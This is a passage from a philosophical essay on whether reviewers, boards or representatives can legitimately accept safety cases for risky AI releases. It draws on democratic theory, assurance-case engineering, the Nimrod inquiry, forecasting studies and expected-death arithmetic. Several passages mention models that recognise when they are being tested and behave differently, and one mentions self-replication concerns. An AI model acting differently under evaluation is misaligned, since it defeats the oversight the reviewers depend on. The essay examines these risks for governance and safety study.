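As worded, Brennan's competence principle covers only decisions imposed by force or the threat of it. But he defends it partly by arguing that exposing people to undue risk is unjust, and that reason doesn't depend on force. The bystanders in the hypothetical release can't opt out of the risk, and some of them might die. They seem entitled to at least as much care as a patient gets from a physician.

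Estlund's charge of fallacy also applies to imposing risk, with a small change of wording: "You may be right that the risk is small, but what entitles you to run it with my life?" This is as good a question as the original. His acceptability requirement is harder to transfer because he proposed it for authority and coercion. We would need a separate argument that exposing people to a lethal risk is similar enough. Without that argument, the requirement might also rule out driving a car past a pedestrian.

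Another of Estlund's ideas is that people can come under an authority if it would be wrong of them to refuse consent. This seems unlikely to help developers justify a release that could kill bystanders. Estlund says the idea is plausible for authority rather than for coercion or other "invasive actions", and such a release looks more like an invasive action than a command.

Viehoff's conditions limit only the duty to obey, so they don't count against giving an expert panel the power to reject a safety case. They also don't show that the panel may approve one on everyone's behalf.

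Competence appears to be necessary for legitimate acceptance, since nobody should approve a danger to others without understanding it. But understanding the danger doesn't by itself give anyone the right to approve it. Requiring competence is also of little use unless somebody can check whether the requirement has been met.

### How engineers judge confidence

Safety engineers have worked on this problem for decades, and *Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, sets out one of the more rigorous methods. People who use it to write a safety case try to make each step of the argument deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. They then search for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt the argument. Rebutting defeaters are reasons to think a claim is false, and undercutting defeaters are reasons to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, which might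 still be true. The writers record each defeater and how they answered it.

According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby don't think a single number can capture confidence in a case. They consider the positive argument, the doubts raised against it, and the doubts that remain. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) adds that someone must explicitly accept the remaining doubts before the case is complete.

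Simpler scores leave out too much. Some engineers count defeaters, so a case with 12 of its 18 defeaters answered scores 12|18. That score doesn't show whether the other six are trivial or fatal.

Probabilities are more informative but hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues reached their figure of 99.3% for each part of a seven-part cyber argument in two ways, by multiplying the probabilities and by adding up the doubts. Confidence falls as an argument gets longer, and by multiplication an argument with 50 such parts would deserve only about 70% confidence. Barrett and colleagues note that the result could improve if several different arguments supported the same claim, because the others could still hold if one failed.

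They also tried to make the probabilities less subjective by adapting the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. They used language models as the experts. Other people can repeat the exercise and read the reasoning, which is better than an unexplained hunch, but a reproducible estimate can still be wrong. The researchers knew of no standard guidelines for how frontier developers should assess confidence, and they recommended that outsiders help search for defeaters, since developers have blind spots about their own systems.

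### Testing the person who signs

A person can accept a good safety case without understanding it. In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues proposed that decision-makers write a "Personal Understanding Statement", a small safety case about themselves whose main claim is that they understand enough to make this particular decision. The signer has to understand the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and why they face this decision rather than some alternative.

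The signer should be able to reason through each of these, explain it, predict what would change if conditions changed, challenge it, and say how to revise it. One proposed test is to give the signer a plausible but flawed argument written by an AI and see whether they notice the flaw. Signers must also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. They may rely on other people's understanding, but they must say where they do and why that trust is justified.

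A team of four tried the method for 12 weeks by playing roles at RobotCorp, an invented company that makes robots that work alongside people. Its chief executive wanted to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The team began with Google DeepMind's published safety case but found that they couldn't rely on it, because it covered use inside Google under Google's own oversight. It also concerned harms that reviewers interpreted as those above $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million.

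The team then wrote its own argument and listed 18 defeaters. One was that nobody had derived the argument's numerical target, a risk of 1 in 10,000. The team eventually changed the decision, so that RobotCorp would invest in better controls and more evidence and decide about deployment later. This is encouraging, because the exercise replaced an approval that nobody could justify with a more modest decision that was perhaps justifiable. While preparing their understanding statements, team members also discovered gaps in their knowledge of a case they had helped to write.

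The team devised the tests of understanding but never tried them on a decision-maker, so we don't know whether they would separate people who understand a case from people who have merely prepared well. The team also hadn't gathered evidence for the new controls, and the case was too immature for them to analyse the remaining doubt. The inventors of the method helped to run the trial, and the trial had no comparison group using an ordinary safety case.

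A chief executive may defer to a chief technology officer, who defers to the head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues don't yet know how the executive could show that this chain of trust is justified.

### The Nimrod case

In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the fleet, QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had accepted the case.

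The Nimrod Review (2009), the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that probably destroyed the aircraft, which was fuel reaching a very hot pipe. BAE Systems had left many hazards open or unclassified, and QinetiQ had endorsed the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. People treated the safety case as a way to document what they already believed.

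The Nimrod safety case involved a manufacturer with long experience, an outside adviser and a specialist customer, which is more formal review than many frontier models get. They had the expertise to find the fault but didn't use it. Approving the Nimrod would have satisfied a rule that only requires qualified people to make the decision, but it would have violated Brennan's principle, which requires competent people to decide competently each time.

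Feakins and colleagues warn that safety cases for frontier AI can likewise become "paper safety" that only confirms a decision. They say aerospace engineers can explain why an engine is safe by pointing to choices made throughout its design, while AI developers more often argue that a finished model is safe because they tested it and found no serious problem. Each uneventful release may also encourage reviewers to assume that the next model will be safe, much as 30 years of flying encouraged the Nimrod's reviewers to assume that it was safe.

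### What forecasters' records show

If we can't easily test how well reviewers understand a case, we might look at how often they have been right. For catastrophes, forecasting studies are the closest thing to such a track record.

The newest large survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of prediction, about the future of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports its results from May and June. The panel considered a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. These are the median expert's probabilities:

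| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A median can hide a great deal of disagreement. An earlier report on the panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts across all questions, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. Another panel's answers sound more pessimistic. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 5% for every one of 24 risks, even with practical safeguards. The two panels are hard to compare because "catastrophic" can mean anything from a very costly accident to the deaths of hundreds of millions of people.

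Discussion doesn't reliably lead experts to agree. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave specialists and superforecasters four months to exchange arguments and rewarded them for sharing their best ones. The specialists were more worried, especially about AI. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither group changed the other's views much. The researchers suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views, particularly about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong.

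Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. That supports premise 2. However, individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

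Specialists and superforecasters did badly on AI. Specialists had given a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%, to AI systems reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which they did in July 2025. More recent forecasts have been mixed in accuracy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, though they underestimated progress on one cybersecurity benchmark by 20 percentage points. In spring 2026, the median expert on the longitudinal panel predicted that by the end of the year an AI would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

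Accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, which is the most troubling result for the epistemic view. We have decent evidence that experts as a group judge better than the public on questions with answers in a few years, but very little evidence about which expert to believe when they disagree about a catastrophe.

### The fourth reviewer

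The executives in the hypothetical release face this kind of disagreement. Three reviewers put the risk at 1 in 10,000, while the fourth gives an upper limit of 1 in 100.

One option is to take the median. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so the rule has some merit. The median here is 1 in 10,000, or 0.1 expected deaths. The fourth reviewer's estimate doesn't affect it, and wouldn't even if it were 1 in 2.

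The average gives a very different answer. If all four opinions count equally and we use the fourth reviewer's upper limit, expected deaths are 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 10, or about 2.6. If the benefits of the release would justify at most one expected death, the executives should refuse it when they give the fourth reviewer's figure more than about 9% of the weight. They could not determine from the forecasting data whether the right weight is 5% or 25%.

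They would do better to examine the reason for the disagreement. The fourth reviewer claims that the developer's evidence can't support such a low figure, whatever the true risk is, which in Assurance 2.0's terms is an undercutting defeater. The developer's tests may have been too easy, or the model may have been able to tell that it was being tested. Outvoting the reviewer doesn't answer this objection. If the other three relied on the same tests, their agreement adds much less than three independent confirmations would.

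The executives should therefore ask the other three reviewers to explain the objection in their own words and then answer it. If they can, the fourth reviewer may change their mind, or at least have to say what is wrong with the answer. If they can't, the developer can gather better evidence or narrow the release, as the RobotCorp team did. The executives could also accept the doubt openly and sign the decision. But they would then expose bystanders to a danger they knew their evidence might understate by a factor of 100, and the bystanders could fairly complain even if the accident never happened.

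## Does a fair procedure make acceptance legitimate even if the answer is wrong?

Suppose representatives of the people at risk, rather than the executives, hear all four reviewers and accept the safety case, even though the fourth reviewer is right. The representatives are mistaken, but they may still have had the right to make that decision.

In *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, Peter (2008) contrasts pure proceduralists, who think a fair procedure is enough, with instrumentalists, who think political equality is worth having only if it leads to better results.

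Peter explains the difference with a distinction from Rawls. Rawls calls a criminal trial imperfect procedural justice because we know what a correct result would be, convicting only the guilty, but no procedure guarantees it. In pure procedural justice, there is no correct result apart from the procedure. In a fair lottery, for example, nobody is the correct winner before the draw, so whoever wins is entitled to the prize.

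Peter argues against instrumentalism from the fact that reasonable people disagree about what would be best for their society. Instrumentalists need a standard of good outcomes before they can judge a procedure, but people disagree about that standard too. Peter also borrows the economist Amartya Sen's idea that people don't just fare well or badly but also have goals of their own. Respecting them therefore means letting them take part in evaluating the options. In the invented example, one person might accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths in return for better medicine, while their neighbor would not. Neither is unreasonable, which might suggest that the right answer is whatever they settle on fairly.

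### The coin-flip objection

Estlund argues that fairness can't be all that matters in a procedure, because if it were, we could flip a coin. If a procedure is fair when everyone has an equal chance of influencing the outcome, then a coin toss is fair, because nobody has any influence at all. It also costs much less than an election. The representatives could skip weeks of testimony and agree that heads means release, but hardly anyone whose life was at stake would accept this. Estlund thinks we want a procedure to take account of people's views because we expect those views to be at least somewhat intelligent.

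Peter replies that the strong form of this objection fails because deliberation also helps people form their preferences and decide what belongs on the agenda, which a coin flip does not. But Peter accepts a weaker version, that proceduralists who talk only about fairness don't make clear what people learn by deliberating.

However, most of that learning could still happen with Estlund's coin toss, because it replaces only the votes. The representatives could question all four reviewers, change their minds, redraft the options and then toss the coin. The toss would still be absurd, because nothing they had learned would affect the decision.

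### Why a mistaken verdict can bind

Estlund models his own view, epistemic proceduralism, on the jury trial. If a jury acquits someone, other people have a duty not to punish that person privately, and if it convicts, the jailer has a duty not to free the prisoner. Within limits, these duties hold even if the verdict is wrong. Otherwise, any jailer or vigilante who disagreed with a verdict would be permitted to override it.

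But the verdict would lose this force if courts drew names from a hat, because a jailer would then seem to have no reason to follow it. Estlund lists the features that help a trial find the truth: evidence, testimony, cross-examination, equality between the two sides, and deliberation by the jury. Even a wrong verdict is binding partly because trials tend to get the answer right.

Estlund thinks democratic laws bind us in the same way. The procedure must do better than chance, and it must be the most accurate of the procedures acceptable to all qualified points of view. It needn't be very accurate, and Estlund doesn't rely on Condorcet's jury theorem, a mathematical argument that large groups can be almost infallible. The result gives people a moral reason to comply, but not necessarily a reason to believe it is correct. On this view, the fourth reviewer could accept that the representatives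 were entitled to decide and keep saying they were wrong.

The people involved also have to try to decide well. Estlund says juries would lose their authority if jurors did little to reach good verdicts. Similarly, if representatives approved every safety case after a short presentation, no one would be obliged to accept their decisions, however fairly the public had chosen them.

### Consent that nobody gave

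A tendency to get things right doesn't by itself explain why anyone has to obey. The traditional explanation is consent, but most people have never consented to their government. Estlund says that if authority required actual consent, no state would have a claim to our obedience.

He replaces actual consent with "normative consent", the idea that people can come under an authority if it would be wrong of them to refuse consent. Otherwise they could escape a duty by refusing immorally. In his example, a society has no public system of criminal justice, and some people devise jury trials much like ours. It would be wrong for others to refuse to accept the trials' authority, mainly because everyone with a qualified point of view can see that the trials are reasonably good at finding the truth.

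A similar argument might work for AI developers. If there were no reliable check on dangerous models, and somebody set up a competent and fair review board, a developer would probably be wrong not to accept its authority. The developer would then have a duty to obey when the board rejected a safety case, even if the board had made a mistake.

The argument still doesn't justify approvals. In *Reply to Commentators*, Estlund (2009) writes that authority, the moral power to require action, "doesn't permit anyone to do anything to anyone". A developer could therefore have a duty to obey a refusal without an approval entitling it to endanger bystanders.

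Some critics think we don't need consent even to explain duties. Gopal Sreenivasan argues that whatever facts would make it wrong to refuse consent might create the authority directly. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* (Hall, 2024) similarly argues that an urgent moral task can give us a duty to follow somebody's lead without any duty to consent to their authority. Estlund answers Sreenivasan with an example about a car. Someone might suggest that the facts that lead us to sign a contract for my car could entitle you to take it without one, but until they explain how, we have no reason to give up the contract. This dispute matters little for a safety board, because on either account the developer has to stop when a competent board tells it to.

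### Can a fair discussion make a model safe?

Peter proposes pure epistemic proceduralism as a rival to Estlund's view. Like Estlund, Peter thinks we should care about knowledge as well as equality. But Peter holds that a decision is legitimate if it results from deliberation that is politically and epistemically fair, whether or not the procedure tends to find answers that are correct by some independent standard.

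For epistemic fairness, Peter suggests four conditions from the philosopher of science Helen Longino:

- There must be publicly recognized forums where people can criticize evidence, methods and assumptions.
- People on each side must respond to criticism from the other.
- There must be public standards for evaluating claims, which people can also criticize.
- People must have roughly equal intellectual authority, so that wealth or power doesn't pass for knowledge.

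Peter mainly objects that Estlund undervalues dissent. If we treat a procedure as a way to find the correct answer, we will tend to see people who still disagree afterwards as mistaken. Longino points out that researchers often share unstated assumptions, which criticism from other perspectives can expose. The fourth reviewer might expose one by asking why the other three assume that a model will behave after release as it did in tests.

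This explains well why the fourth reviewer is valuable, but it is hard to apply to a claim such as "this model will not cause an accident", which is true or false whatever the procedure. If the discussion meets all four conditions and the model then causes an accident that kills 1,000 people, the participants were still wrong about the model. Peter's argument from reasonable disagreement about values doesn't help here, because the likelihood of an accident doesn't depend on anyone's values.

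A defender of Peter could reply that legitimacy is different from truth, and that nobody has direct access to the truth anyway. We can't observe a probability of 1 in 10,000 by watching one model for a year, so in practice we have to judge a claim like that by how well it has stood up to tests and criticism, which is what Longino's conditions concern.

But suppose two boards meet Longino's conditions equally well, and an auditor tests them with safety cases containing deliberate errors. One board catches 90% of the errors and the other catches 50%. Bystanders have an obvious reason to prefer the first board. Estlund can explain that reason, but Peter can do so only by appealing to whether the boards' answers are correct. The pure view is more plausible when the question is whether a known risk is tolerable, because there may be no correct answer independent of the procedure. Peter's later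 hybrid theory, which lets clear evidence limit what a vote can make legitimate, is also easier to apply to safety cases.

### Is fairness doing any work?

Estlund's view may have the opposite defect of giving fairness no independent role, according to an argument by Ben Saunders that Lister (2010) reports in *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority*. On this reading, democracy is better than rule by experts only because people can reasonably doubt who the experts are. If they couldn't, equality would be no objection to letting the experts rule.

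Peter reads Estlund differently, as requiring a procedure to be recognizably democratic before its accuracy matters at all. But some of Estlund's remarks support Saunders. He sees nothing wrong with a minority losing every vote, unless the results are unjust or would improve if the minority had a better chance of winning. Suppose representatives of one region vote against every release and always lose. Estlund would ask whether the approvals were unjust to that region. Many people would think the region also had a complaint about never getting its way, but that complaint has no basis in Estlund's theory.

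According to Estlund, we ought to consent to a procedure because it solves a serious moral problem. Hall argues that if a procedure that favors knowledge solves the problem better, we ought to consent to that one instead. Estlund's usual answer is that people can reasonably dispute who the experts are. But Hall would exclude only the clearly ignorant, and thinks nobody could reasonably object to identifying them.

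Estlund defends his demographic objection by pointing to literacy tests for voters, which American officials used to disadvantage people because of their race. He thinks people could reasonably object to a new test even if it showed no racial effect, but he admits that he has no further argument for this. The demographic objection is also less persuasive for a safety board than for an electorate, because we can require board members to understand the safety case without taking away anyone's right to choose them or to object to what they do.

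Lister raises a separate problem, which is that there may be no procedure acceptable to all qualified points of view. A rule that requires unanimity then needs a default, and reasonable people can disagree about what it should be. Developers may think they are free to release a model unless someone can justify stopping them, while bystanders may think nobody should expose them to danger without a justification, so each side favors a default under which it would win. Buhl and colleagues adopt the bystanders' default by placing the burden of proof on developers, but that choice needs its own defense.

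### From verdicts to permissions

We can compare a safety board to a jury even though a jury judges a past act and a safety board permits a future risk. An acquittal can also endanger third parties, since the defendant may be guilty and attack someone else. A parole board is a closer comparison because it has to predict whether a prisoner will be dangerous after release. If the board studies the evidence carefully and the prisoner kills someone, we can think it made a mistake without denying that it was entitled to decide.

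However, people who may be innocent have a strong claim to their freedom, and a developer has no comparable claim to release a model. The state must either punish a defendant or let them go, while a developer can usually wait and gather more evidence. So a safety board has to do better than refusing approval, as well as better than flipping a coin.

Suppose that half the safety cases that reach the board are sound, with 0.1 expected deaths per release, and half are unsound, with 10. A board that judges each kind correctly 60% of the time does better than chance. Out of 100 cases, it accepts 30 sound ones and 20 unsound ones, so the average accepted release has about four expected deaths. If the benefits of a release justify at most one expected death, bystanders would be better off if the board rejected everything. With equal accuracy on both kinds, the board would need to be right about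 91% of the time to bring the average down to one.

It could also reach that average by being cautious. A board that accepted only half of the sound cases would do as well if it accepted just 5% of the unsound ones. Criminal courts are similarly cautious, since they acquit whenever there is reasonable doubt and so let some guilty people go. A safety board should give the benefit of the doubt to the bystanders rather than to the party being judged.

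Even a highly accurate board needs more than normative consent to justify its approvals. Estlund thinks that accurate and generally acceptable procedures can make it permissible to enforce laws, but extending either this view or his acceptability requirement to lethal risks would take a further argument.

### The same dispute about arguments

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about what makes an argument good. One side is pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument developed by Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst. It treats arguing as a discussion in which one person defends a claim and another doubts it. The two agree on some starting points and rules. The doubter then asks critical questions, and the claim succeeds if the defender can answer them. The rules are good if they help to resolve the disagreement ("problem validity") and both people accept them ("conventional validity").

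Suppose a developer claims that a model will not cause an accident, and a reviewer doubts it. Both assume that the model will behave after release as it did in tests. The reviewer asks whether the tests covered the most dangerous situations and whether anyone could have altered the results. The developer answers well, so the claim passes review. But neither had evidence for their shared assumption, which may be false because this model can tell when it is being tested.

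Harvey Siegel and John Biro think such a discussion can follow every rule and still reach an unjustified conclusion. In *Rationality, Reasonableness, And Critical Rationalism* (2006), they imagine two white racists who disagree about voting for a black candidate. One reminds the other of their shared prejudice, and they agree not to vote for him. Both accept the rules and the conclusion, but their prejudice doesn't justify that conclusion. By the same reasoning, the reviewer in the safety example has agreed with the developer without good reason to think the model is safe.

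Garssen and van Laar reply in *A Pragma-Dialectical Response to Objectivist Epistemic Challenges* (2010) that we need arguments most when we have no agreed way of telling which premises are true. If a safety claim must rest on "known truths", somebody has to decide what is known, and that person could be wrong too. The reviewer can always open another discussion to challenge the assumption about testing.

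They also appeal to the Münchhausen trilemma. If every reason needs a further reason, we must give reasons forever, argue in a circle or stop at a claim we haven't justified. In a safety case, test results support the claim, an audit supports the test results, and something else has to support the audit. Garssen and van Laar think the developer can stop at a reason the reviewer accepts.

Siegel and Biro (2010), in *The pragma-dialectician's dilemma*, would let the developer stop arguing when the evidence is sufficient and there is no good reason to doubt it. On their view, a premise can need support even if nobody has challenged it, which seems clearly right for safety cases. The people who accepted the Nimrod's safety case agreed that the aircraft was safe, but fuel still reached a hot pipe.

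Siegel and Biro add that we can't judge criticism without asking how strongly it counts against a claim. If someone says that Amsterdam is the most crowded city in Europe, evidence that it has the lowest population density would be a serious objection, but the beauty of its canals would not. Similarly, a board that only counted the objections a developer had survived would learn little about the model.

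Garssen (2023), in *A Reaction to Critique from the Epistemological Sidelines*, answers that pragma-dialecticians said only that a surviving claim had passed a critical test, not that it was justified. If both people overlook a flaw in the reasoning, they have reached a "quasi-resolution" and haven't settled their disagreement. People nearly always discover this in hindsight or with an outsider's help. Garssen leaves the separate problem of false starting points to experts in the relevant subject.

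Siegel (2024), in *Arguing About Arguing with Arguments*, asks why we should care whether a claim passes a test if passing gives us no reason to believe it. This question is hard for anyone who has to sign a safety case, because they need a reason to think the model is safe. A reviewer running out of questions gives them such a reason only if the reviewer was likely to ask the right ones.

The two theories may be compatible, as both sides have suggested, because one concerns how to conduct a discussion and the other how to evaluate an argument. A safety board has to do both. Drawing on pragma-dialectics, the board could also counter shared assumptions by including critics who don't accept the developer's starting points.

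### What a fair review would need

The jury trial, Longino's conditions and Garssen's quasi-resolutions suggest six requirements for reviewing the hypothetical release. A requirement serves fairness if it would still matter when the board never made mistakes, and it serves accuracy if it would still matter when nobody had a right to a say.

| Requirement | In the invented release | What it serves |
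|---|---|---|
| Notice | The people at risk learn of the plan while they can still affect it | Mainly fairness |
| Access to evidence | Their representatives and all four reviewers can see the test results | Both |
| An independent decider | Nobody who profits from the release decides whether it goes ahead | Both |
| A right to object | The fourth reviewer and the people at risk can challenge the case and get an answer | Both |
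| Written reasons | The board explains why it accepted the case and how it answered the main objections | Both |
| A way to reopen | New evidence can suspend the approval before an accident happens | Mainly accuracy |

Even if the board were infallible, the people at risk would have a claim to know what it was about to do with their lives. Telling all of them would do little for accuracy, because the board could consult just the few likely to spot an error. A real board will sometimes find out that it was wrong and need to reopen a case, which an infallible board would never have to do.

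It is difficult to give people access to evidence that could help attackers or competitors. The board could let a few representatives and specialists see it in confidence and publish a summary. That would protect accuracy better than fairness, since everyone else would have to trust the people who had seen it.

An equal right to object does little for bystanders who have no specialists if the developer can afford 50. Estlund argues that when one side distorts a discussion, treating both sides identically may not repair it, and departing from the ideal in the opposite direction may work better. The board could therefore pay for specialists who work only for the people at risk, without giving the developer the same help.

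Written reasons create a puzzle for any board that votes. Estlund discusses an example from Christian List, in which a university committee must decide whether a candidate excels at both teaching and research. A safety board could split in the same way:

| Member | Is the argument sound? | Is the risk tolerable? | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
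| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board rejects the safety case even though most of its members think the argument is sound and most think the risk is tolerable. Estlund isn't troubled by such results, because a group can make a decision without having a single consistent opinion. But the board would have no shared reasons to publish. Each member could publish their own reasons, which would also show the developer what it had to fix.

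The power to reopen a case matters more for a safety board than for a jury, because the board's mistake may not have hurt anyone yet. Peter describes Elizabeth Anderson's theory of democracy, based on John Dewey's work, which values dissent after a decision because it can reveal that a policy is failing. Peter objects that Dewey assumes people share goals. That assumption is fairly safe when the goal is to prevent a lethal accident, but the board can't wait for an accident to show that its policy has failed. It has to respond to earlier signs, such as a near miss or proof that the model behaves differently during testing.

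Suppose the fourth reviewer had asked whether the model recognizes tests, and the developer had persuaded the representatives with a careful but wrong answer. If the review met all six requirements and was cautious enough, the representatives have a good argument that they were entitled to accept the release. Suppose an outside researcher then shows, six months later, that the model does recognize tests. If the representatives refuse to reopen the case, the fairness of the original approval doesn't justify the risk from then on.

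## Do good outcomes make acceptance legitimate?

Most people at risk from the hypothetical release would probably care more about whether the accident happens than about how a board reached its decision. Defenders of the outcome view start from that concern. They would choose whichever way of reviewing safety cases leads to the best results, whether or not it gives the public a vote.

### Procedures as tools

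Richard Arneson, one of the bluntest defenders of this position, instrumentalism, argues in *Defending the purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy* (2003) that when democracy is legitimate, it is because over time it produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative. In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019), he calls every political regime a "tool". Steven Wall supports this view indirectly in *Democracy and equality* (2007) by arguing that the ideal of political equality can't justify institutions by itself. If Wall is right, democrats lose one of the main reasons for valuing democracy apart from its results.

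Political scientists have a similar idea. *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (Mittiga, 2021) cites Fritz Scharpf's distinction between input legitimacy, which comes from people's part in making a decision, and output legitimacy, which comes from how well the decision serves them. An unelected food-safety agency has little input legitimacy, but it can have a lot of output legitimacy if food poisoning is rare. Scharpf's distinction allows both to count, whereas Arneson thinks only results matter.

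Instrumentalism can support democracy over rule by experts. Arneson, who is "for democracy, on instrumental grounds", denies that anyone has a right to political power, whether as an expert or as a citizen. Experts might make better laws and still produce a worse society, because voting may encourage people to care about the common good. An instrumentalist would give METR a veto over Anthropic's releases if this led to better results, and take it away if developers responded by hiding evidence. The case for public participation would likewise depend on whether it in fact improves such decisions.

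Instrumentalism also leaves open what counts as a good result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that Arneson and Wall treat political equality as less important than other kinds of equality. But Arneson points out that an instrumentalist can include people relating as equals among the good results. On that version, shutting bystanders out of a decision would be a harm even if the model turned out to be safe, though large enough benefits could outweigh it.

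### A safe result at Trinity

An instrumentalist must also choose whether to judge a decision by its actual results or by the results people could have expected when they made it. The first atomic bomb test shows how much these can differ.

Before the Trinity test, some physicists worried that the heat of the explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air react with one another, and that the reaction would spread through the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions supplied it, even on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, so the reaction was unlikely to spread. But Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that their report ends by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental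 basis. The Manhattan Project exploded the bomb in July 1945, and the atmosphere did not ignite.

It is unclear whether the people in charge knew that the atmosphere couldn't ignite. Häggström argues that we know this now but they did not know it then. The report is dated 1946, so the physicists issued their call for further work after the test. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* cites a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical division, as evidence that physicists already knew ignition was impossible. The decision rested on good evidence if Bethe remembered correctly, but it was a gamble with everyone's life if Häggström is right. To settle this, we would have to find out what the physicists knew in July 1945, which we can't infer from the fact that the atmosphere survived.

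Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that further research was needed. The company released it, and no such disaster followed.

A safe result like this is some evidence that the reasoning behind a decision was good, but often very little. In the invented example, suppose we initially think the developer's argument is equally likely to be sound (a 1 in 10,000 chance of the accident each year) or unsound (1 in 100). A year without an accident lowers the probability that the argument is unsound from 50% to about 49.8%. Even 100 such years would lower it only to about 27%.

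People can learn more from accidents, as British industries did from Windscale and Piper Alpha, but only if somebody survives. If an accident killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the procedure that allowed it. Until then, the procedure would have a perfect record of avoiding such accidents, because people can only look back on gambles they survived.

Actual results are more useful for judging a procedure that people use many times. Arneson evaluates whole regimes by how they work over time, and we could evaluate a safety board the same way if the harms were frequent and survivable, such as fraud committed with chatbots. But if the harms are rare catastrophes, a board could be reckless for decades without an accident. Actual results also can't help someone who has to accept or reject a safety case today, so an instrumentalist who wants to guide that person has to use expected results.

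### Counting expected deaths

Häggström applies this test to an AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product.

The total is far larger if we also count people who would never be born. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on Earth. The table uses both figures.

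| Chance that everyone dies | Expected deaths among people alive now | Expected lives lost if 10<sup>16</sup> future people count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> | Almost none | Almost none |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 10 billion |
| 2% | 160 million | 200 trillion |

Häggström doesn't fully trust such calculations, because they multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Pascal's wager, that even a small chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God, has the same structure. Some of Bostrom's larger estimates, which include people living in other galaxies, give trillions of expected deaths even for a risk of 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. Häggström thinks crossing a street probably has a greater chance than that of setting off a global catastrophe, so anyone who took these numbers literally could hardly justify doing even that. He would give the figure of 8,000 very serious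 weight, but he won't call the risk forbidden on that basis alone or say how large the benefits would have to be to justify it.

This reservation gives developers limited help, because it concerns tiny probabilities and Häggström puts the current risk from AI in double-digit percentages. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 if progress is rapid, which is not tiny. Like Buhl and colleagues, Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers, so developers can't use uncertainty about the probability as a reason to go ahead.

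### Thirty-five small risks

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept from AI development. His own is 2%. He argues that plenty of other things could destroy us, and that AI might save us from some of them.

Häggström warns against applying a limit like this separately to each new model. If each release carries an independent probability *p* of catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe in *n* releases is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 2%, this first exceeds 50% after 35 releases. Several companies releasing a few models a year could quickly reach that number, even if every release stayed within the limit.

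If the total risk from 35 releases is to stay at 2%, each can carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700. A board that reviews one safety case at a time therefore needs to know how many others it and its counterparts abroad are likely to accept.

The formula is a reasonable warning but not a forecast, because the risks may not be independent. The 2% may mostly reflect doubt about whether models of a certain kind are dangerous at all. In that case, if the first one is harmless, the next few probably are too, and the total risk stays much closer to 2%. The risk could also rise with each release, because developers keep making their models more capable.

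### What waiting costs

An instrumentalist also has to count what people lose when a board rejects a safety case. Suppose that releasing a powerful model now rather than in a year would save a million lives through better medicine, and that a year of further safety work would remove its risk of killing everyone. If only the 8 billion people alive now count, waiting saves more lives than releasing now when that risk is above 1 in 8,000. If Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future people count too, the threshold falls to 1 in 10 billion.

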